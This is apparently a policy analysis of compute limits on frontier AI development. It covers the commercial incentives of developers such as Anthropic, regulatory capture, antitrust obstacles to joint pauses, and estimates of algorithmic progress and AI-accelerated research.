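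Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, and the critic David Karpf holds this against Amodei. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be reconciled, and points out that he was worried enough to write an essay but not to delay the sale. The complaint is fair given the comparison with OpenAI, but it is weaker as evidence about compute limits, because postponing the sale would not have changed Anthropic's training plans, at least until money ran short.

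On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next main training run. This was a small sacrifice of compute, since the company's other research continued. The other steps it reported may have been larger sacrifices. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Holding back a finished model directly reduces sales, whereas starting training later reduces them only if the model then comes out late. In his November essay,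 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Without amounts, outsiders can't tell how much weight to give this claim.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that morning and were soon up about 8%, at $98.85, so investors seemed to think the delay would not harm the company. If commercial interest explains which limits a firm accepts, the firm should accept one that raises its value.

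One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. The shares had dipped below their issue price of $83 the week before. If $98.85 was 8% up, they had closed at about $91.50 before the announcement, so they had already risen by at least 10% in a few days before the delay was announced. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption could also have attracted buyers, although the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. Amodei could not have known how the market would react when he decided to wait, so the rise is better evidence of what investors believed than of why he waited.

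The 14-day waiting period fits the commercial explanation more closely. Amodei wants a period of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to release models and keep pace. Anthropic adopted the shorter period alone and left the longer one until its rivals would have to observe it too. A sincere fear of falling behind would also explain this, but either way competition limits what the company will do by itself.

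### Researchers with a stake and researchers without

Alignment-first authors who work for a developer depend on it for their salaries and often own part of it, though they don't lease data centres themselves. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts include $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, which suggests that some of its staff are now very wealthy.

An alignment-first author is by definition someone whose plan does not rest mainly on limiting AI development, so it would prove nothing to find that such authors seldom propose compute limits. The comparison has to take in people who write about AI safety more generally. These are the ones whose plans have come up so far:

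| Author | Tie to a developer | Place of compute limits in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | Prefers waiting periods and capability thresholds |
| Bowman | Employed by Anthropic | None; compute is something Anthropic may lack |
| Carlsmith | Joined Anthropic during his series | One possible form of restraint |
| Hobbhahn | Runs an outside testing organisation | None in his plan for short timelines |
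| Leicht | Independent | Doubts a pause and many pacing mechanisms |
| Larsen and Dean | Independent | Central, as a cap on research compute |
| Scher and colleagues | Independent (MIRI) | Central, as a ceiling on training |

None of the table's three entries with a tie to Anthropic makes compute limits central, whereas two of the four without such a tie do. This pattern is consistent with bias from employment, but seven cases are very few, and all three insiders come from the same company. Hobbhahn and Leicht also show that people who aren't paid by a developer can omit or doubt compute limits. Sastry and colleagues' paper further complicates the explanation, because it listed compute caps as an option despite having five OpenAI authors.

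Even a much larger table could not show that money had changed anyone's mind, because people choose employers that suit their views and may leave when their views change. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and on the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke outside its offices at a protest calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Two days after OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, former employees sent Newsom the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe, and warned that AI companies were racing to build systems that might cause critical harm. Each departure makes the remaining staff look more united, even if nobody who stayed has changed their view.

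Someone who has seen a company's experiments may also have good reasons, which they can't publish, to think that a ceiling on training runs would do little. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that person's view came from the experiments or from loyalty to an employer.

Following the same person through a change of employer would be more informative. If an author stopped supporting compute limits soon after joining a developer, and gave no new argument, that would suggest bias. If the author already doubted the limits before taking the job, the job could hardly be the cause. People can keep their shares after they leave a developer, and even giving the shares away doesn't fully remove their financial interest. An employee who has pledged shares to a charity still wants them to be valuable, and now the charity does too. If AI safety organisations receive much of the money from donated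 Anthropic shares, some writers who look independent will have a stake in the company's success.

The open letter Pacing the Frontier is some evidence that owning equity in an AI company does not strongly influence people's positions. Its signatories include Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, who presumably have more to lose than almost anyone from a slowdown that hurt the company. But signing did not commit them to a limit on Anthropic's compute.

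### A limit that could raise profits

A cap on research compute makes the simple profit explanation less convincing. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a company's chips that serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, giving the company almost 2.7 times as much capacity to sell without buying more chips.

A cap on research compute would seem useful to Anthropic. The company pays a premium for short-term compute, so it is probably short of chips, and a cap would let it move some from research to customers. It could also still use the chips it has promised to buy, which might sit idle under a limit on total compute. If the cap bound every leading developer, none would have to worry that a competitor's research budget would produce a much better model. A firm that cared only about next year's profit ought to find such a cap attractive.

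Developers still have commercial reasons to dislike it. They are already cutting prices, and they would all gain capacity to sell at the same time, so the extra chips might each earn much less than chips do today. Larsen and Dean also want companies to log every workload and publish how they divide their compute, and rivals could learn a good deal about a company's plans from that information.

The biggest cost to a developer would probably be a fall in the value of its shares, because Larsen and Dean expect their cap to delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, profits that arrive a year late are worth about 9% less today. A company worth $1 trillion would lose about $90 billion if all of its value depends on those profits, and less if some of its value comes from existing sales. Extra sales during the delay would offset some of the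 loss. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would gain or lose overall, so commercial interest can't explain its choice very well.

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic should be able to tolerate a cap that applied equally to every American developer, and its finances do not explain why he asks for a waiting period instead. Leicht argues more generally that different types of pacing have different political economies. A company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for compute has good reason to fight a limit on its total compute, but much less reason to fight a rule about how it divides that compute.

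So far no leading developer has asked for a research compute cap. Larsen and Dean published their proposal for one only on 18 November, so it is too early to conclude much from this. If a developer kept rejecting such a cap after its accountants had found it profitable, commercial interest would not explain the rejection.

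## Do regulatory capture and competition law explain it?

People use "regulatory capture" to make two claims about AI developers. Critics say that big companies want rules that small ones can't afford to follow. If they are right, the public should distrust the limits that developers propose. Some developers and safety authors fear that limits would entrench the leading companies, concentrate power, or look like an attempt to do so, which might explain why developers propose so few. How well either claim applies to compute limits depends on the type of limit.

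### Who gains from which rule

An imaginary large developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, a little less than Anthropic's, and plans a training run of 10^28 FLOP. An imaginary small developer has annual revenue of $50 million and plans a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose every developer needs a licence, and the lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is about 0.02% of the large developer's revenue but 20% of the small one's, which could easily put the small one out of business. The large developer might even profit from the rule. If the licence drove out ten small developers with a combined revenue of $500 million, and a tenth of that revenue moved to the large developer, it would gain $50 million in sales after spending $10 million on the licence.

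If every developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt, the small developer pays nothing, while one with $510 million pays about 2%. Mid-sized companies are then at the greatest disadvantage, because they compete with small firms that pay nothing and very large ones that the cost barely affects. But a cost of 2% is much easier to survive than one of 20%.

A ceiling on training runs affects the largest developer first. Under the 10^27 FLOP ceiling that Aguirre and Miotti chose, a large developer planning a 10^28 FLOP run has to shrink it by 90%. A small developer whose runs use 10^25 FLOP could use a hundred times as much compute before reaching the ceiling.

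| Rule | Effect on the large developer | Effect on the small developer | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence costing $10 million a year | Costs 0.02% of revenue | Costs 20% of revenue | Large |
| Same licence, with an exemption below $500 million in revenue | Costs 0.02% of revenue | None until it grows | Small |
| Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP | Shrinks its run by 90% | None until its runs are 100 times bigger | Small |

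The capture argument is a strong objection to a costly licence but a weak one to a compute ceiling. A company that wanted to shut out start-ups would be foolish to ask for a rule that stopped its own biggest runs and left the start-ups' runs alone.

A very low ceiling is an exception. MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but lets owners keep running models trained with more. A company that already had a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could go on selling it, while a newcomer would have to match it with a hundredth of the compute. Better algorithms might make up the difference, but the treaty restricts research into those too. A ceiling set above anything yet trained would not give existing companies this advantage.

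A compute ceiling could also benefit a big company that expected a richer rival to outspend it. Anthropic might be such a company, since Google has many more chips, yet Amodei has not asked for a ceiling. This is mild evidence against the theory that Anthropic favours whatever holds its rivals back.

A cap on research compute is roughly neutral between large and small companies. If every company may use 15% of its chips for capabilities research, one with a million chips can use 150,000 and one with 10,000 can use 1,500, so the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1.

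### From Altman's licence to Sacks's dare

The argument over regulatory capture took off after Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He said that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that he would prefer a threshold based on what a model could do. He also said that he did not want the rules to hold back less capable open-source models. Despite this proposed exemption, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei that October of attempting regulatory capture.

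In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Perhaps OpenAI never saw licensing as a way to keep rivals out. Or it may have decided, once it had more competitors, that a licence would do it more harm than good.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail outside tests, which revived the charge of regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the company to a brand-name drug maker designing an approval process too expensive for generic drugs. The comparison has some force, because a compulsory test costs money and a group that gives its model away has no sales to pay for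 it. Its strength depends on the price of the test and on which models must be tested.

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, said that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval at a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn accepts that big companies find compliance cheaper, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation kills competition in general, but it is less reassuring about an industry with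 only a handful of leading firms, where losing even one would matter.

After Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Three days later, Andrew Ferguson made the same point more sharply. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an exemption from competition law at the same time. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

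Ferguson worried that regulation could keep newcomers out and that an exemption from competition law could then let the established companies agree not to compete. A legal ceiling on compute would avoid both problems, because it would add no large fixed cost for small developers and the leading companies would not need permission to agree on anything.

Sacks wanted the companies to act without the government, but David Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that they would not be independent if the money came from people invested in Anthropic, and that they would soon apply for jobs at the company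 if they earned a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earned. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Karpf says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require testing and auditing that the company already does. This kind of capture is subtler than a fixed fee, because a company that has already paid for a safeguard loses nothing when the law requires it, while its rivals have to catch up. The same accusation would be much harder to make about a compute ceiling, because no leading developer has adopted one.

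### The developers' reply

In a post on X in August, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He also favoured stricter government tests for the leading models than for the rest. In his preferred version of pacing, only developers of the very best models would have to slow down, while companies catching up could continue. He wrote that this would hurt the leading developers' business and help their challengers, including those that publish their models.

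Anthropic's request for a threshold that California could raise partly supports Amodei. And if only the leaders have to slow down, pacing works much like the ceiling in the example above. But his defence makes regulatory capture a weaker explanation for leaving ceilings out. If he is comfortable with a rule that holds back the best models and spares the others, he can't consistently reject a high ceiling for favouring incumbents, because it would do the same. He doesn't make that argument in the post, where he uses fairness to small companies to defend regulation.

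Fear of looking self-interested doesn't explain much either. By September Amodei had proposed a government power to block models and an exemption from competition law, and he acknowledged in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. Someone that worried about looking self-interested would have avoided both proposals. A compute ceiling that restricted the biggest companies most would have been easier to defend.

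### Who ends up with the power

Concentration of power is a broader objection than capture, because a limit can concentrate power even if nobody intends it to. Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could backfire. Kahn quotes Sacks as writing that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

In his August post, before Sacks drew that contrast, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because more compute makes for more capable models. He argued that publishing a model's weights helps less than people hope, because the advantage then moves to whoever has the most chips to run it. If he is right, a ceiling on training compute would weaken one cause of concentration, because the richest company could no longer get a better model from a bigger training run. That company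 would still have more chips for serving customers and running experiments.

The harder problem is who enforces the ceiling. MIRI's system of joint American and Chinese approval would take power from companies and give it to two governments, which could abuse it by approving their friends' projects or keeping the best models for themselves. This risk is a serious objection to MIRI's plan, but a weaker one to a limit that affects only a few companies, because a high ceiling with no exceptions leaves officials less to decide than a low one with permits. The objection also applies to Amodei's own plan for a government that can block models.

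### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

If the leading developers took up Sacks's dare and agreed among themselves to train smaller models, they might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning the companies can't offer a justification.

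Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why a joint pause could fall into the second category. Competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products restrict output, and the Supreme Court ordinarily condemns such agreements without further inquiry.

A court that did apply the rule of reason might still refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, so a defendant can't argue that competition itself is the danger. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the agreement. But a company's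 lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation and treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' proven loss).

Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on the design, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. There is little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend than a formal contract to pause but riskier than independent decisions. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

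The features that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. Developers would want firm commitments, notice of one another's test results, and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff could use all of these as evidence in court. Even checking compliance is risky. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Department of Justice has argued that competitors can violate Section 1 merely by exchanging information, even in aggregated form.

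Companies may legally watch each other and respond. In *Brooke Group*, a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court called such behaviour "not in itself unlawful" when the companies have no agreement. So one developer could pause and hope that others follow, but it would have no way to make them pause too, which is the problem an agreement is meant to solve.

In September, Amodei wrote in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several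 weeks.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The complaint presents Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

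The case has an obvious weakness, because none of the replies committed its author to a particular way of slowing down. Still, after a few friendly posts led to a class action, a lawyer would be very unlikely to advise a client to sign a joint limit on training.

### What would clear the way

Felstead says the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models pass certain thresholds. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. The White House accord is voluntary, so it does not offer this protection.

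Congress could instead let the companies make their own agreements. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but no such exemption had become law when the subscribers sued. The idea has little support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", and describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, not the narrow waiver that Amodei had mentioned.

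Most of the competition-law experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. A company can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition.

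Guidance would help with some forms of cooperation more than others. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, asked the agencies to presume that joint ventures limited to work such as research and testing are good for competition. That would protect companies that test models together, but not necessarily companies that agree to train smaller models. A favourable letter from the federal agencies also wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, is more optimistic, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

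Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2023, and Felstead's analysis came out more than two months before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic did not invent the legal worry to avoid Sacks's dare. Competition law is a good explanation for why the companies have not signed a binding agreement with one another.

### Is a compute limit harder to defend in court?

Competition law makes other joint limits risky too, not just limits on compute. If competitors agreed to wait before using new models in research, they would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which is what the subscribers complain about. A joint capability threshold might be riskier, because it could keep a finished model off the market. An agreed ceiling on training runs would restrict a step in making the product, and a court could easily treat that as a limit on output too.

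A research compute cap might be slightly easier to defend than the others. It frees chips to serve customers, so the companies could argue that it lets them sell more. But customers would still wait longer for better models, and the companies would have to reveal how they use their chips. An independent auditor could keep that information from competitors, as it could under a waiting period.

None of this applies to a limit that a company adopts alone. Anthropic needed no waiver for its 14-day waiting period, and it would need none to cap its own research compute. Competition law also doesn't stop a company from asking Congress to impose a limit on everyone. Amodei's November essay outlines a law, which could include a compute ceiling with no more legal risk than a waiting period.

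## Do better algorithms make compute limits pointless?

A legal compute ceiling would limit the number of operations, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same number. A training run too small to be dangerous this year may be big enough in three years. If so, a ceiling could fail even if it were perfectly enforced.

### How a fixed ceiling wears out

Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability takes C FLOP to train today, and that better methods divide the compute needed by a factor g every year. After t years, the same ability takes:

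C / g^t

Suppose that training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today (C) and that better algorithms divide this requirement by 3 each year (g). After two years, a developer would need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If g is 9, the developer would need about 1.2 × 10^24. A government that set a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would keep the ability out of reach for a little over two years in the first case and a little over one year in the second.

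If 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, which few organisations can afford. If g is 9, training a model with the same ability two years later costs about $1.2 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers estimate g by studying existing models. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a g of about 2.8, usually rounded to 3, and a 22,000-fold reduction in compute over the period. The method assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the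 estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho now thinks that 3 is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess was about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This covers all of training, including post-training, which follows a model's basic training on text. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

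The range is so wide because companies seldom disclose their training compute and because models max out benchmarks too soon for the benchmarks to track progress over years. One common method is to pick a level of capability and measure how the smallest training run that reaches it shrinks over time. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a g of 5^12, or roughly 240 million.

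More careful versions also give high figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Its main method gives a g of 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60, using a weighted average across several levels of capability. One commenter thought 60 was too high but 3 was too low. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

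Controlled experiments give lower estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs with public collections of training text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the different combinations using up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

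| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | What 10^26 FLOP falls to in two years | Years to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and designs | 1.57 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 10.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Basic training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly basic training | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10 | 10^24 | 2.0 |
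| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A developer that is catching up can copy other people's methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which makes g look large. *GATE* (2025), which models the economics of AI automation, acknowledges that better methods may cut the cost of existing AI abilities faster than they produce new ones, but its model doesn't separate the two effects.

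The right rate for judging a ceiling therefore depends on whether every country observes it or only one. Under a worldwide ceiling, nobody could train a stronger model for others to copy, so the catch-up rates would exaggerate how fast new dangers arrived. Developers in a country that observed the ceiling alone could keep learning from bigger models abroad. The 1.57 rate is probably too low even for a worldwide ceiling, because Patel and Han left out reasoning training, the biggest recent improvement.

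### Some improvements need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements had produced the 22,000-fold saving. They trained small language models with recent improvements removed, first one at a time and then together. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute, and all of them combined saved less than 90%.

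The large savings came from two changes that helped more as training runs grew. The more important was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the size of 2023 training runs, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage.

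The other change was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Together with the smaller improvements, the two changes cut the compute needed at 2023 budgets about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements would have cut it only about 20-fold.

Growing compute therefore produced part of the g that researchers measured, so a ceiling that stopped this growth would also lower g. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the effect using the first version of Gundlach's paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months, a g of about 1.9, if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better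 than people had thought. This weakens the case for also banning research, which MIRI's draft treaty supports with a g of 3.

This is the best technical argument for ceilings, but it relies on tiny models. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. The study also covers no inventions after 2023. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than the 10^18 FLOP in Forethought's comparison, and a developer at that ceiling already benefits from the Transformer at large scale. Nobody has measured how many further improvements remain to be found at 10^24 FLOP.

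### Getting more from one training run

The formula measures a model's training by its total number of operations. Developers can now add a great deal of capability with methods that barely change that total or don't count towards it.

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in steps, often by rewarding correct answers. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard maths problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute already used to train GPT-4o. They thought using the same amount to extend GPT-4o's basic training would have made almost no difference.

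A ceiling can include this compute, but each FLOP it forbids provides much less protection. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. MIRI's draft partly accounts for this by limiting further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in all. If so, its reasoning training could have used up to forty times MIRI's limit.

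A limit on training compute does not cover compute used at run time, when a user can let a model think for longer, have it try a problem many times, or connect it to tools such as a web browser. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, finds that the run-time price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Each year, the same chips can therefore do about three times as much of the same work as the year before. Only a limit on the total stock of chips, or on how companies use them, would restrain this, and that limit would also become less effective as algorithms improve.

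Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student gets much of the benefit of the teacher's training, but regulators often count only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

More recent results depend on the student's size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American maths competition, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho, who wrote the article, guesses that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. He doubts it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because students often do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind.

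The FLOP limits in MIRI's draft would do little to stop distillation. About 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output can be enough to distil it. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that text once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. That is well below the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1 is already public, so MIRI would have to rely on the draft's other restrictions.

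Better accounting would close some of these gaps. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want regulators to count all the compute a project uses, including failed attempts and the training of any teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer left out the teacher when it reported a direct cost of less than $6 million. But they would exempt models that others have published for free. This exemption is sensible for a rule about who must file reports, because a small company can't trace the history of everything it downloads. In a compute ceiling it would be a large loophole, since the best public model could teach everyone else's models without adding anything to their totals.

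### When AI does the research

Most of these estimates describe years when people did nearly all the research on better methods, but that has begun to change. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

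METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The main estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

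Outsiders can't fully check the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. But a company that wants to look cautious has little to gain from a report that it is speeding up. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already met that definition. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

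METR measured capability, so converting its result into g requires an assumption about the sources of past progress. If compute and better software (algorithms and data) each contributed half, and compute has kept growing at its old rate, software progress must be 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. A developer that used to cut its compute needs by a factor of 3 a year would now cut them by a factor of 3^2.8, making g about 22. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for total progress, software progress would be 1.8 times as fast as before and g would be about 7. Either value of g would weaken a compute ceiling much faster than the 3 that MIRI assumes.

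AI might even speed up its own improvement without any extra compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this possibility. It starts from the moment when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's compute stays fixed. Leaving out some constants, the model has two equations:

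R = L^α × C^(1−α)

growth of S = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the quality of the software, measured by how much the company can get from its compute. R is research effort, which combines the labour of the AI researchers, L, with their compute for experiments, C. If λ is below 1, doubling R less than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S.

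Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on r, which is λ × α divided by β. If λ × α is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and each doubling of S takes about 7% less time than the one before. Raising β to 0.75 lowers r to 0.8, and each doubling then takes about 11% longer than the last. Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so it is uncertain whether progress would speed up or fade. In the model, r also shrinks as software approaches a physical limit, so growth can't continue forever.

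Forethought ran the model many times with different values. It estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years' worth of recent AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth would. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and places little faith in the exact numbers.

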